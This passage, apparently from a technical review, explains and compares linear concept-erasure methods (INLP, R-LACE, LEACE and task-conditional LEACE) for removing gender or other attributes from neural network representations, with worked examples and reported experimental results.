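Alternating updates are not guaranteed to converge, even on a convex set, and Ravfogel and colleagues saw the loss fluctuate during training. They therefore pause regularly to freeze P, train the classifier θ to convergence, and test it on held-out data. They stop when θ does no better than the majority baseline, and they keep that P.

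This resembles the test with new probes that exposed the leakage in Elazar and Goldberg's encoders. The test is more conclusive here because fitting a linear classifier to fixed vectors is a convex problem, so training does not get stuck in a poor solution, whereas a nonlinear probe might fail only because it trained badly. In the paper's experiments, removing one dimension was enough to bring linear gender classifiers close to the majority baseline.

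### LEACE: make the group means equal

*LEACE* replaces the search with a formula based on the theorem mentioned earlier, that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss over several predictions is at least the loss of the average prediction. For example, suppose a logistic classifier gives two women scores of −1 and 3, where a positive score means "woman". Their losses are 1.31 and 0.05, which average 0.68. If both had the average score of 1, each loss would be 0.31.

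Replacing each person's score from a linear classifier with the average score of their group cannot increase the loss, by Jensen's inequality. Because the classifier is linear, a group's average score is the score of its mean vector. If all the groups have the same mean vector, everyone now has the same score, so for any linear classifier, some constant guess does at least as well.

Conversely, suppose the means differ. The best constant guess is a linear classifier with all its weights at zero. With cross-entropy loss and two equally common groups, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that point is minus a quarter of the difference between the group means. In the example this is (−0.5, 0), so a small positive weight on x₁ lowers the loss, and the constant guess is not the best linear classifier. Therefore, if logistic regression cannot predict an attribute better than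 a constant guess, neither can a linear classifier trained with any other convex loss.

The theorem has an equivalent form in terms of covariance. Let Σ_XZ be the matrix of covariances between each feature and each value of the concept. Each entry is the share of examples in a group multiplied by the difference between that group's mean and the overall mean for one feature. The entries are all zero exactly when the group means are equal. An edit of the form r(x) = Px + b changes this matrix to PΣ_XZ, so the edit erases the concept if and only if

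PΣ_XZ = 0

The constant b shifts every vector by the same amount, so for two groups the condition requires P to send the difference between their means to zero. The only orthogonal projection that does this by removing a single dimension removes the direction of that difference. Subtracting one mean from the other therefore gives the single direction that R-LACE searches for.

### Why the best projection is oblique

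The condition PΣ_XZ = 0 specifies which directions P must remove but not where it must send the vectors. LEACE uses this freedom to minimise the mean squared change. With μ for the overall mean, its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), which transforms the data so that the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened group means differ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For the vector (2, 2) in the example, where μ is (0, 0), the calculation goes as follows.

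1. Whiten. The vector becomes (1.15, 1.15), and the women's mean (1, 0) becomes (0.79, −0.21).
2. Project the whitened vector onto the direction of the whitened mean. Here the result is (0.79, −0.21) itself.
3. Reverse the whitening, which gives (1, 0).
4. Subtract this from the original vector, which leaves (1, 2).

Whitening transforms the data so that the regression weights and the difference between the group means point in the same direction, which makes an orthogonal projection the right choice. After the whitening is reversed, the overall edit is usually oblique, meaning that it no longer moves vectors at right angles to the surface they land on.

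In the example, LEACE maps each vector (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). The orthogonal projection replaces x₁ with 0, which loses everything in x₁, including the part unrelated to gender. LEACE uses x₂/2 instead because x₂ is correlated with x₁, and x₂/2 is the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. This does not reintroduce gender information, because x₂ has the same mean for women and men. The average squared error falls from 2 with the orthogonal projection to 1.5 with LEACE.

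| Edit | Where (2, 2) goes | Women's mean afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.2, 2.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Orthogonal removal of (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |

LEACE and one round of INLP move every vector to the same line, the one through (0, 0) and (1, 2). INLP moves each vector the shortest distance to the line, so it changes the vectors less, but it leaves the group means apart. LEACE moves each vector parallel to the difference between the means, so both means end up at the same point. With two groups and a least-squares classifier, INLP's first round finds the same surface as LEACE in any number of dimensions, but moves the vectors onto it in the wrong direction.

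The LEACE paper gives an even simpler case. One feature is a random +1 or −1, and the other is the sum of that feature and the label, which is also +1 or −1. Setting the second feature to zero and replacing it with a copy of the first both erase the label, but the mean squared change to the representation is 2 for the former and 1 for the latter.

The same LEACE solution minimises the average squared change however the features are weighted. The proof reconstructs each output feature separately, as accurately as possible, from the parts of the vector that are uncorrelated with the concept. Each reconstruction is already the best available, so giving one feature more weight than another does not change the solution.

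If the label of every input is known when the edit is applied, a still smaller edit is possible, which the paper calls Oracle LEACE. With two groups, it subtracts each vector's own group mean and adds the overall mean. In the example, every woman's vector moves by (−1, 0) and every man's by (1, 0), a mean squared change of 1. But this requires knowing each person's gender at the time of use, which an employer trying not to use gender may not want to record.

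One drawback of oblique projections is that they can make a vector longer, which orthogonal projections never do. LEACE maps (0, 2) to (1, 2), for example. When the researchers edited every layer of a language model, some vectors grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The mixture still erases the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0 satisfies it too.

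### Other methods that equalise the means

Several groups developed similar methods at about the same time, but without the theorem. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, describe spectral attribute removal (SAL), which computes the covariance between the vectors and the attribute, ranks directions by how strongly they covary with it, and removes the strongest with an orthogonal projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose mean projection, which removes the difference between the two group means. Fair PCA, by Matthäus Kleindessner and colleagues, adapts principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data into fewer dimensions.

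*LEACE* shows that all three guarantee linear guardedness with suitable settings. With two groups and a single number for the label, SAL and mean projection are the same method, and they make the orthogonal edit that changed the vectors by 2 in the example. Neither uses the correlations between features, so both usually change the vectors more than LEACE does.

SAL's results depend on how many directions the user chooses to remove. When Shao and colleagues removed one direction from word embeddings, a linear classifier predicted gender as well as before. Removing two reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. One direction should be enough for two groups if the vectors have a mean of zero, as SAL's derivation assumes. Otherwise, the strongest direction can be close to the overall mean instead of the difference between the groups, which may explain why removing one direction was not enough.

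Mean projection also helped to explain an earlier result for INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that INLP made word embeddings agree better with human judgements of word similarity, raising the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489. They called this surprising, since a projection can only lose information, and suggested that many words had a large gender component unrelated to similarity. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by applying random projections after a single mean projection, so the gain seems to come from removing dimensions in general rather than from removing gender. A change seen after many INLP rounds may therefore have little to do with the concept being removed, which is a problem for anyone using INLP to test what a model relies on.

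Haghighatkhah and colleagues also point out that relying on the mean is a weakness because a few outliers can shift it a long way. For example, a single feature might equal 1 for 100 women, 0 for 99 men and 100 for one more man. Both groups have a mean of 1, so the feature is linearly guarded and logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess. Yet a rule that labels everyone above 0.5 a woman is right for 199 of the 200 people.

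Equal group averages do not guarantee fair decisions. *LEACE* proves that when a concept is linearly guarded, every linear score has the same average in each group. But a decision usually depends on whether a score passes a threshold. In the same example, the average score is 1 in both groups, yet all of the women and only 1% of the men pass the threshold.

As a remedy, Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose using the Tukey median, a multidimensional version of the median that outliers affect much less. Projecting out the direction between the two groups' Tukey medians guarantees that any linear classifier will make at least roughly n/d errors on n points in d dimensions. They prove that no single projection can guarantee a higher order of magnitude in the worst case. But computing a Tukey median in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so they recommend the mean in practice. Outliers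 as extreme as those in the example are probably rare, and in their experiments on word embeddings one mean projection was enough to reduce a linear classifier to chance accuracy.

### What the guarantees do not cover

All three methods protect only against linear classifiers, as the papers that introduced them acknowledge. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the attribute, and in 2022 they called the removal of nonlinear information an open challenge. Even a linear final layer does not guarantee protection when the main task has more than two classes, as profession prediction does. The layer's scores usually pass through a nonlinear function that turns them into probabilities, and a second classifier trained on those probabilities can recover some of the erased information.

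*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting the concept without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

The guarantee also depends on the data used to fit the projection. The 2020 paper assumes a large training set from the same distribution as the data the classifier will see later, and acknowledges that this is hard to achieve. LEACE has the same limitation, since it equalises the group means of the data used to fit it. Suppose that in a later batch of biographies the women's mean is (1, 0.5) and the men's is (−1, −0.5). The edit fitted earlier moves these means to (0.25, 0.5) and (−0.25, −0.5), so a linear classifier can tell the groups apart again.

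The LEACE paper applies its edit at every layer of a language model in the hope of protecting the network as a whole, which is nonlinear. It suggests that if this does not work well enough, the most promising alternative may be to change how the model is trained, as adversarial methods do.

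## The case that both approaches share a flaw: trusting the classifier

INLP and adversarial training both rely on a classifier to decide which parts of a vector carry the concept. INLP uses a linear classifier trained to predict the concept, and adversarial training uses the adversary. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier is unreliable because it may use features that only correlate with the concept. Removing the features it uses can then delete information that the task needs, leave the concept in place, or both.

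Under a causal standard of success, a feature belongs to the concept if it changes when someone changes the concept in the input, for example by rewriting a biography about a woman so that it describes a man. All other features count as task features, and good removal leaves them unchanged. This standard suits fairness and interpretability better than privacy, because someone trying to learn a person's gender gains as much from a correlated feature as from a causal one.

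### How a probe with perfect accuracy can go wrong

Earlier critics had noted that a probe will use correlated features if they raise its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that it may use them even when they add no accuracy at all. Their premises are mostly generous to the probe:

1. The encoder is fixed, and its vectors separate neatly into concept features and task features.
2. The concept features alone let a linear classifier predict the concept with 100% accuracy.
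3. Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on such data if it trains for long enough.
4. Among the nearest examples, the task features also happen to separate the two values of the concept.

Under these conditions, the trained probe always gives the task features some weight.

Suppose each biography has a gender feature g, positive for women, and a profession feature m, positive for nurses and negative for surgeons. The examples nearest the gender boundary are female nurses at (g, m) = (1, 0.5) and male surgeons at (−1, −0.5). All the others have g = 2 or −2 and m = 0.5 or −0.5, in every combination. A probe that uses only g always predicts gender correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that uses 2g + m is also always correct, but its margin is 1.12, so training that maximizes the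 margin selects it over the first.

The general proof works the same way. Turning the probe slightly towards the task features reduces the margin by an amount proportional to the square of the angle and increases it by an amount proportional to the angle itself, so a small enough turn gives a net increase. Examples further from the boundary can lose some margin without lowering the minimum.

The proof shows that the weight on the task features is not zero, but not how large it is. It also assumes that the concept is perfectly separable, which is unlikely for something like dialect in tweets.

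### What this does to each method

INLP projects out the probe's direction, (2, 1) in the example. This moves a female nurse from (2, 0.5) to (0.2, −0.4) and a male nurse from (−2, 0.5) to (−0.6, 1.2). A profession classifier that uses only m, the second coordinate, treats them alike before the projection but afterwards labels the woman a surgeon and the man a nurse. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing and prove that later rounds cannot undo it. They also prove that the vectors keep shrinking as long as INLP finds new directions to remove, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

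The analysis of adversarial training covers a fixed encoder followed by one trainable linear layer, a linear task classifier and a linear adversary. The task classifier uses a single weighted sum of the features, so the analysis needs only one number per person. Ideally, this number would depend only on the profession feature m. But if gender separates the examples nearest the profession boundary, adding a little of the gender feature g increases the task margin. No one's score changes sign, so the adversary's accuracy stays exactly the same and it cannot detect the change.

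The combined objective also favours the encoder that uses gender if two further conditions hold. The profession and gender labels must agree on the examples nearest the profession boundary, and gender must help the task classifier there more than it helps the adversary. The proof's adversary has one weight and no adjustable cutoff, so it is much weaker than the networks researchers use. The theorem therefore shows that training can favour a wrong solution, but not that it usually does.

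### The experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested both methods without imposing these assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, for the three real datasets and added up pretrained word embeddings for the synthetic one.

| Data | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words such as "never" |
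| Tweets from the PAN16 collection | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Tweets labelled for dialect | Sentiment | Race |
| Synthetic sentences | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

The experiments varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation, and 0.8 matches the usual skew in the tweet experiments.

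The test of INLP started with a task classifier that had no reason to use the concept, because it was trained only on examples with one value of the concept. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On the synthetic sentences, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance (50%) at every level of correlation, and faster when the correlation was stronger. On the sentence pairs, accuracy fell to chance at every level except κ = 0.5. On both sets of tweets, it fell below 60% when the labels were correlated.

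Stopping INLP earlier did not solve the problem. On the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, task accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing only the parts of a sentence that determine its length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, a larger shift than before INLP. This result also undermines experiments that treat a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that the model used the concept.

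These runs may exaggerate the damage because they kept the task classifier frozen, whereas INLP as published retrains the last layer. Retraining can help only if the representation still contains the task information. In the nurse and surgeon example, one round of INLP puts everyone on a line where no cutoff separates the professions.

To evaluate adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues used a spuriousness score, which looks at the minority examples, where the usual correlation between task and concept is reversed:

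score = |1 − (classifier's accuracy on the minority) / (clean classifier's accuracy on the minority)|

If a clean classifier gets 80% of the minority examples right and the tested classifier gets 60%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on the sentence pairs but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on either set of tweets. On the synthetic data, ordinary training scored zero and adversarial training scored worse. With a clean classifier for the sentence pairs, the method's score stayed low for six iterations and then rose.

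The score measures what the task classifier uses, which a probe on the vectors cannot do. Kumar and colleagues therefore object to Elazar and Goldberg's conclusion that adversarial removal fails whenever a new probe can recover the attribute. They argue that the task classifier might ignore the information the probe finds. This objection is reasonable for fairness but not for privacy.

### Does the argument survive balanced data?

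The fourth premise can hold even when the data is balanced, because it concerns only the examples nearest the boundary. There may be few of these examples and hundreds of task features, so some combination of features will often separate them by coincidence. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the concept occupies a single dimension, the probe uses task features only if those features separate these examples.

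Balance does seem to limit the damage. INLP did not reduce the sentence-pair classifier to chance at κ = 0.5. Ravfogel and colleagues' own tweet results from 2020 follow the same pattern:

| Share of African-American English among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Some of the accuracy loss at 80% is desirable, because the original classifier was benefiting from dialect. But accuracy after INLP was 75% on balanced data, where dialect does not help. If INLP had removed only the benefit from dialect at 80%, accuracy should have stayed near 75% instead of falling to 67%.

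This happened even though Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier within one sentiment class. This makes the theorem's fourth premise harder to satisfy, since sentiment cannot help predict dialect among tweets with the same sentiment. However, other correlated features remain within the class, and running many rounds still has drawbacks.

### Does it reach LEACE?

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other methods based on probing classifiers will fail in similar ways. *LEACE*, published a year later, trains no classifier, so the theorem does not apply to it. It computes the group means and equalises them, so a few examples near a boundary cannot determine its result.

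The underlying problem remains because group means also reflect correlations. In a simpler version of the example, g and m are always exactly +1 or −1, and there are equal numbers of women and men. If 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, the women's average on the profession feature is 0.6 and the men's is −0.6. LEACE must remove that difference too, so it maps (g, m) to (0, m − 0.6g).

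| Person | Profession feature before | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | −1 | −1.6 | −1 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −0.4 | −1 |

After LEACE, the average representations of women and men are both zero, so a logistic regression trained on everyone learns nothing about gender. But a profession classifier that had ignored gender now gives male nurses a score four times as high as female nurses. If the professions were balanced by gender, LEACE would delete only the gender feature g and leave the profession feature m unchanged.

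### Conditional leakage

The table also shows the leakage within a profession that Ravfogel and colleagues warned about in 2020. Anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can now infer their gender perfectly, since 0.4 means a woman and 1.6 means a man. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this conditional leakage, meaning that the vector reveals something about the attribute beyond what the task label reveals. They distinguish it from imputation, which is guessing that a nurse is probably a woman without looking at the vector.

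The covariance between the vectors and the attribute is the sum of two parts. One is the average covariance within the task classes. The other comes from differences between the classes, which have different mean vectors and different shares of women. LEACE makes the total zero. If the task and the attribute are correlated and the classes still have different means, the between-class part is not zero, so the within-class part must cancel it. In the example, the two parts are 0.192 and −0.192 when gender is coded as 0 or 1.

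He et al. prove that if the task and the attribute are correlated, any vector that carries task information and is completely independent of the attribute must still leak the attribute within at least one task class. This also applies to adversarial training that fully achieves its goal. Leakage can occur even when the data are balanced. For example, if the task label and the attribute are independent coin flips and the vector records only whether they match, the vector alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but combining it with the task label reveals the attribute completely.

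The main experiment used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "blond hair". It covered 85 pairs of labels, with one label as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute, and used vectors from four pretrained image models. The attacker had access to the task label and was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

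AUROC measures the attacker's success as the probability that the attacker gives a randomly chosen person with the attribute a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Conditional AUROC compares only people with the same task label. After LEACE, the average conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model.

These figures mostly reflect nonlinear information, which LEACE is not designed to remove. A neural network that was not given the task label scored 0.863 to 0.903. On vectors from CLIP, one of the image models, a linear attacker that was given the label scored only 0.579, or 0.619 on the one-third of pairs with the strongest correlations. The conditional effect on linear attackers is therefore real but modest, and part of it comes from fitting LEACE on a different sample of people.

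The effect matters more in their study of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804. This is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone achieves, so a standard audit would find no excess leakage. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis.

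Task-conditional LEACE, proposed by He and colleagues, applies the same formula to the covariances within each task class. For two classes, it removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires both labels for every example, but applying it requires neither. In the example, it leaves the profession feature unchanged, so gender can be predicted only through profession.

On the X-rays, a linear probe for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the conditional version. The strongest attackers did almost equally well against both, at 0.771 and 0.767, so the main benefit of the conditional version is that it damages the task less. On CelebA, the gain was concentrated in strongly correlated pairs, and the overall test was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

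### Reading a comparison table

When the task and the concept are correlated, the method with the lowest leakage is not necessarily the best. In Kumar and colleagues' adversarial experiments on the sentence pairs, probe accuracy stopped at a level that tracked κ instead of falling to 50%. But even a representation containing only task features would give a probe accuracy of about κ, because the task itself helps predict the concept, as occupation does gender in the biographies. If accuracy falls below κ, the method may have damaged the task features, and even at κ the concept may still be present.

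A table that reports only whole-population probes can rank methods in the wrong order. In the X-ray study, an attacker without access to the diagnosis scored 0.857 against task-conditional LEACE and 0.804 against ordinary LEACE. The conditional version therefore looks worse, although the two leak almost equally among patients with the same diagnosis.

A drop in task accuracy is just as ambiguous, since the classifier may have lost a biased shortcut or useful information. Accuracy on the minority examples helps to tell these apart, because it should rise if the classifier lost a shortcut and fall if it lost task information. A more direct test is to run the same method on a classifier known to be clean, where any drop in accuracy is damage caused by the method.

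## Can a linear probe still read the attribute?

The most direct comparison of the two approaches is in the 2022 paper that introduced R-LACE. Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict professions from biographies and tried to remove gender either during training, by gradient reversal, or afterwards, with INLP or R-LACE. They then trained a new logistic regression to predict gender from each set of vectors. This test is easier to pass than one with a nonlinear classifier, which can do everything a linear one can. It also favours projection, which is designed to defeat linear classifiers.

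### The biographies experiment

Ravfogel and colleagues used 255,710 biographies for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing. They represented each biography by the final-layer vector of the marker that BERT places in front of every text. They fine-tuned the ordinary model only to predict profession. The adversarial models were trained the same way, but with an extra output that predicted gender through a gradient reversal layer. This adversary was linear in one version and an MLP with one hidden layer of 300 units in the other. For INLP and R-LACE, the researchers compressed the ordinary fine-tuned model's vectors to 300 dimensions and then applied each method to them.

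The paper has two versions with different figures. The second cites work from 2024 and corrects a mathematical error in the first. The table gives gender accuracy from both versions and takes its other columns from the second. In the first version, from 2022, the two adversarial models had gender accuracies of 99.2% and 99.6%.

| Fine-tuned BERT with | Gender accuracy, 2022 | Gender accuracy, revised | Profession accuracy, revised | TPR gap, revised |
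|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 96.9% | 85.4% | 84.7% | 0.026 |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 54.6% | 53.6% | 83.4% | 0.022 |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 93.5% | 96.3% | 85.4% | 0.026 |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.0% | 62.8% | 83.7% | 0.021 |
| Linear adversary | 99.2–99.6% | 99.4% | 84.7% | 0.026 |
| MLP adversary | 99.2–99.6% | 98.0% | 83.7% | 0.024 |
| Majority baseline | 53.5% | 53.5% | 30.0% | – |

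In both versions, a new linear probe recovers gender almost perfectly after adversarial training and hardly better than a constant guess after R-LACE has removed one dimension. The difference is about 45 points, far more than the variation between runs. (The main text reports three runs of the adversarial models, and an appendix describes five runs of the rest of the pipeline.)

The result for INLP is less stable. In the 2022 version, removing 100 dimensions brought the probe down to the baseline. In the revision, it left about nine points of leakage, and Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that INLP does not completely remove gender from the fine-tuned model.

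The revision's 85.4% probe accuracy on the unedited vectors looks wrong, because the probe scored 96.3% after INLP had removed a direction from them, and a projection cannot add linear information. If a classifier with weights w works on the projected vectors Px, then a classifier with weights Pw gives the same scores on the original vectors, because w·(Px) = (Pw)·x. The best linear probe on the original vectors must therefore be at least as good as the best one on the projected vectors. The probe that scored 85.4% was probably not fully optimized, and the 96.9% from 2022 is a more believable starting point. Measured from 96.9%, adversarial training made gender two or three points easier to read, rather than about fourteen.

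The methods differ much less in profession accuracy and TPR gap. In the 2022 version, R-LACE had a profession accuracy of 85.1% and a TPR gap of 0.117, while the adversarial models had an accuracy of 84.9% and gaps between 0.124 and 0.128. The TPR gaps in the revised version are about five times smaller throughout. A change in how the revision averages the gaps across the 28 professions could account for most of this difference, since the square root of 28 is 5.3. The absolute size of the gaps is therefore not very informative, though comparisons within one version still hold.

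A model can also become somewhat fairer without hiding gender. In the revision, the MLP adversary lowered the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.816 to 0.707, even though a probe could still read gender from that model's vectors 98% of the time. R-LACE lowered the correlation to 0.705.

### Why the adversaries seemed to have succeeded

During training, the adversaries' accuracy always settled below 55%, against a majority baseline of 53.5%. Ravfogel and colleagues remark that researchers commonly take such a figure as a sign that removal has worked. But new classifiers trained on the finished vectors scored more than 40 points higher than the adversaries. Ravfogel and colleagues connect this to the leakage that Elazar and Goldberg had found, and note that it was milder in the earlier work. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiment, the adversary scored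 49% and a new probe 56%.

The linear adversary is the more revealing case because it is the same kind of classifier as the probe. The linear probe's 99.4% therefore can't be explained by greater flexibility, as a nonlinear probe's success could be. A linear rule for reading gender existed in the vector space the whole time, but the adversary was not using it, so the failure was one of optimisation.

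An adversary can perform at chance while a linear probe can still read the attribute. Suppose the vector has two coordinates, g and u, where g is +1 for women and −1 for men and u is unrelated to gender. An adversary with weights (0, 1) uses only u, so its predictions are no better than chance. The gradient passed back to the encoder is proportional to the adversary's weights, so it has no component along g and does not push the encoder to change g. If the encoder stopped there and the adversary kept training, the adversary would soon put weight on g and classify everyone correctly. In real training the encoder also keeps changing, and the adversary can lag behind it indefinitely.

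The corrected mathematics in the revised paper bears on the same point. The 2022 version, and the formula for R-LACE given earlier, put the classifier's minimisation on the outside and the projection's maximisation on the inside. Ravfogel and colleagues had claimed that the order made no difference, because they believed the game was convex in one player and concave in the other. It is not, and the revised objective is

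max over P, min over θ: Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

The projection is chosen first, and then the best classifier against it. A test with a new probe follows the same order, since the vectors are already fixed when somebody trains a classifier on them. An encoder that defeats only the adversary it trained alongside has not solved this version of the problem. R-LACE is not guaranteed to solve it either, because the game is hard in general, but it includes a check that the adversarial models lacked.

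### How fair is the adversarial baseline?

Ravfogel and colleagues trained the adversarial models using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight decay of 10⁻⁶ and momentum of 0.9. They trained for 30,000 batches of ten biographies, or about 1.2 passes through the training set, and kept the model with the lowest loss on the development set. The appendix that describes this training does not include a value for λ, a schedule for raising it or any description of tuning the adversary.

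These omissions matter because adversarial training is sensitive to all three. In the papers discussed earlier, λ ranged from 0.001 to 8, so an untuned value could easily be a poor one. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually to protect the encoder from an untrained adversary. Elazar and Goldberg trained for 50 passes through their data, compared with 1.2 here. A linear head that processes ten biographies at a time receives noisy gradients, and it has to keep up with an encoder of many layers. Gender is almost perfectly readable from that encoder at the start, with the probe scoring 99.8% on frozen BERT.

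R-LACE was tuned more carefully than the adversarial encoder. The researchers chose its learning rate and weight decay on the development set and kept the projection that gave a classifier the highest loss. They could have run a similar check on the adversarial encoder, since fitting a logistic regression to fixed vectors takes much less compute than fine-tuning BERT. The comparison is therefore between a projection chosen for resisting new classifiers and an encoder that, as far as the appendix shows, was not selected on that basis.

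I think a better-tuned adversary would probably get the probe's accuracy below 99%. Elazar and Goldberg's networks lost more than half of their leakage in the sentiment experiment, from 14.5 points to 6.0, and I would be surprised if BERT could not lose any. Training against the MLP adversary also seems to have been unstable, since profession accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary fine-tuned model.

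Getting down to 53.5% is harder. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, restarts and higher λ, but did not reach chance. Some leakage is also to be expected for a geometric reason. *LEACE* proved that a linear probe fails only if the average vectors of women and men are exactly equal, and gradient training makes them only approximately equal. Suppose that in a vector of 768 numbers, as in standard BERT, the two group averages still differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each number. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, any one of them predicts gender correctly 52% of the time, so gender appears to have been removed. A linear probe that combines all 768 is right about 92% of the time. A projection avoids this because it removes the whole direction along which the averages differ.

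The experiment's headline figures support only the conclusion that gradient reversal without reported tuning can leave gender fully readable even when every training signal indicates that it has been removed. They do not establish the lowest leakage that adversarial fine-tuning of BERT can reach.

### What researchers have compared since

No comparison published since 2024 seems to have closed this gap by running a well-tuned adversarial encoder and the projection methods on the same data. Later work mostly treats adversarial training's weakness as established. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) describes adversarial training as often unstable and difficult because of its minimax objective, then studies projections. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that adversarial erasure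 "is often incomplete and optimization can be unstable".

One recent study did tune its adversary properly. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained networks with gradient reversal to score 24,000 synthetic CVs, with deliberately gender-biased scores as the training target. They tuned λ along with the learning rate, dropout, layer sizes and other settings in 50 trials for each of several fairness weights. The inputs were structured CV data and fixed vectors from nine pretrained models, so the adversary could change only the layers on top, as in Han and colleagues' work with DeepMoji.

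A separate gender classifier, trained before any adversarial learning, was right between 96.9% and 99.5% of the time on the original biographies, and between 74.5% and 80.2% of the time after names, pronouns and titles were deleted. Adversarial training made the scores fairer mainly for the original biographies, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that it complements editing the text but does not replace it. Their results show that tuned gradient reversal can help a recruitment model, but not whether gender remained readable inside it, because they judged the adversarial networks by the scores that men and women received and did not train a new probe on the networks' vectors. They also did not run a projection method.

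Recent comparisons of many erasure methods leave out adversarially trained encoders. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) tested seven existing methods, including INLP, R-LACE and LEACE, on frozen vectors from BERT and an image model. Every method in such a test edits the same fixed vectors, so a method that retrains the encoder doesn't fit easily. The 2022 experiment is still the main evidence on this question, although it used a 2018 model and reported no tuning of its baseline.

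### The projection methods against each other

The projection methods are easier to compare, because they can all start from identical vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues also ran INLP and R-LACE on frozen BERT, with these results in the revised version:

| Frozen BERT with | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.8% | 79.9% | 0.029 |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.2% | 79.2% | 0.020 |
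| R-LACE, 50 dimensions | 53.2% | 76.7% | 0.021 |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 99.3% | 79.6% | 0.028 |
| INLP, 50 dimensions | 52.0% | 71.3% | 0.022 |

Removing one INLP direction lowered the probe's accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.3% because, as explained earlier, the classifier's weights do not point along the difference between the group averages. Removing fifty dimensions was enough to stop the probe from reading the attribute, but that was a sixth of the 300-dimensional space, and profession accuracy fell by 8.6 points. R-LACE needed to remove only one dimension, and profession accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

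The 2022 version shows the same contrast, with profession accuracy of 78.9% after rank-1 R-LACE and 71.9% after rank-100 INLP. Allowing R-LACE to remove 50 dimensions lowered profession accuracy by another 2.5 points without further lowering gender accuracy, which supports the advice to choose the smallest rank that works.

The ranking is less clear on the fine-tuned model. There, R-LACE with 100 dimensions lowered profession accuracy to 80.9%, while INLP with the same number kept it at 83.7%. But INLP also left more gender information in the vectors.

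Removing one dimension was enough for R-LACE outside BERT too. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe word vectors, which assign 300 fixed numbers to each word, using the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased words. A logistic regression told the two groups apart almost perfectly beforehand and did little better than chance after R-LACE removed one dimension. With INLP, accuracy was still above the majority baseline after 20 dimensions had been removed. The older method of Bolukbasi and colleagues had no significant effect on accuracy with any number of directions from one to ten.

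"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" also applies R-LACE directly to the pixels of face photographs, shrunk to 50 by 50 and converted to greyscale, for six concepts such as glasses, beards and smiles. After R-LACE removed one of the 2,500 dimensions, a linear classifier scored less than one point above the majority baseline for every concept.

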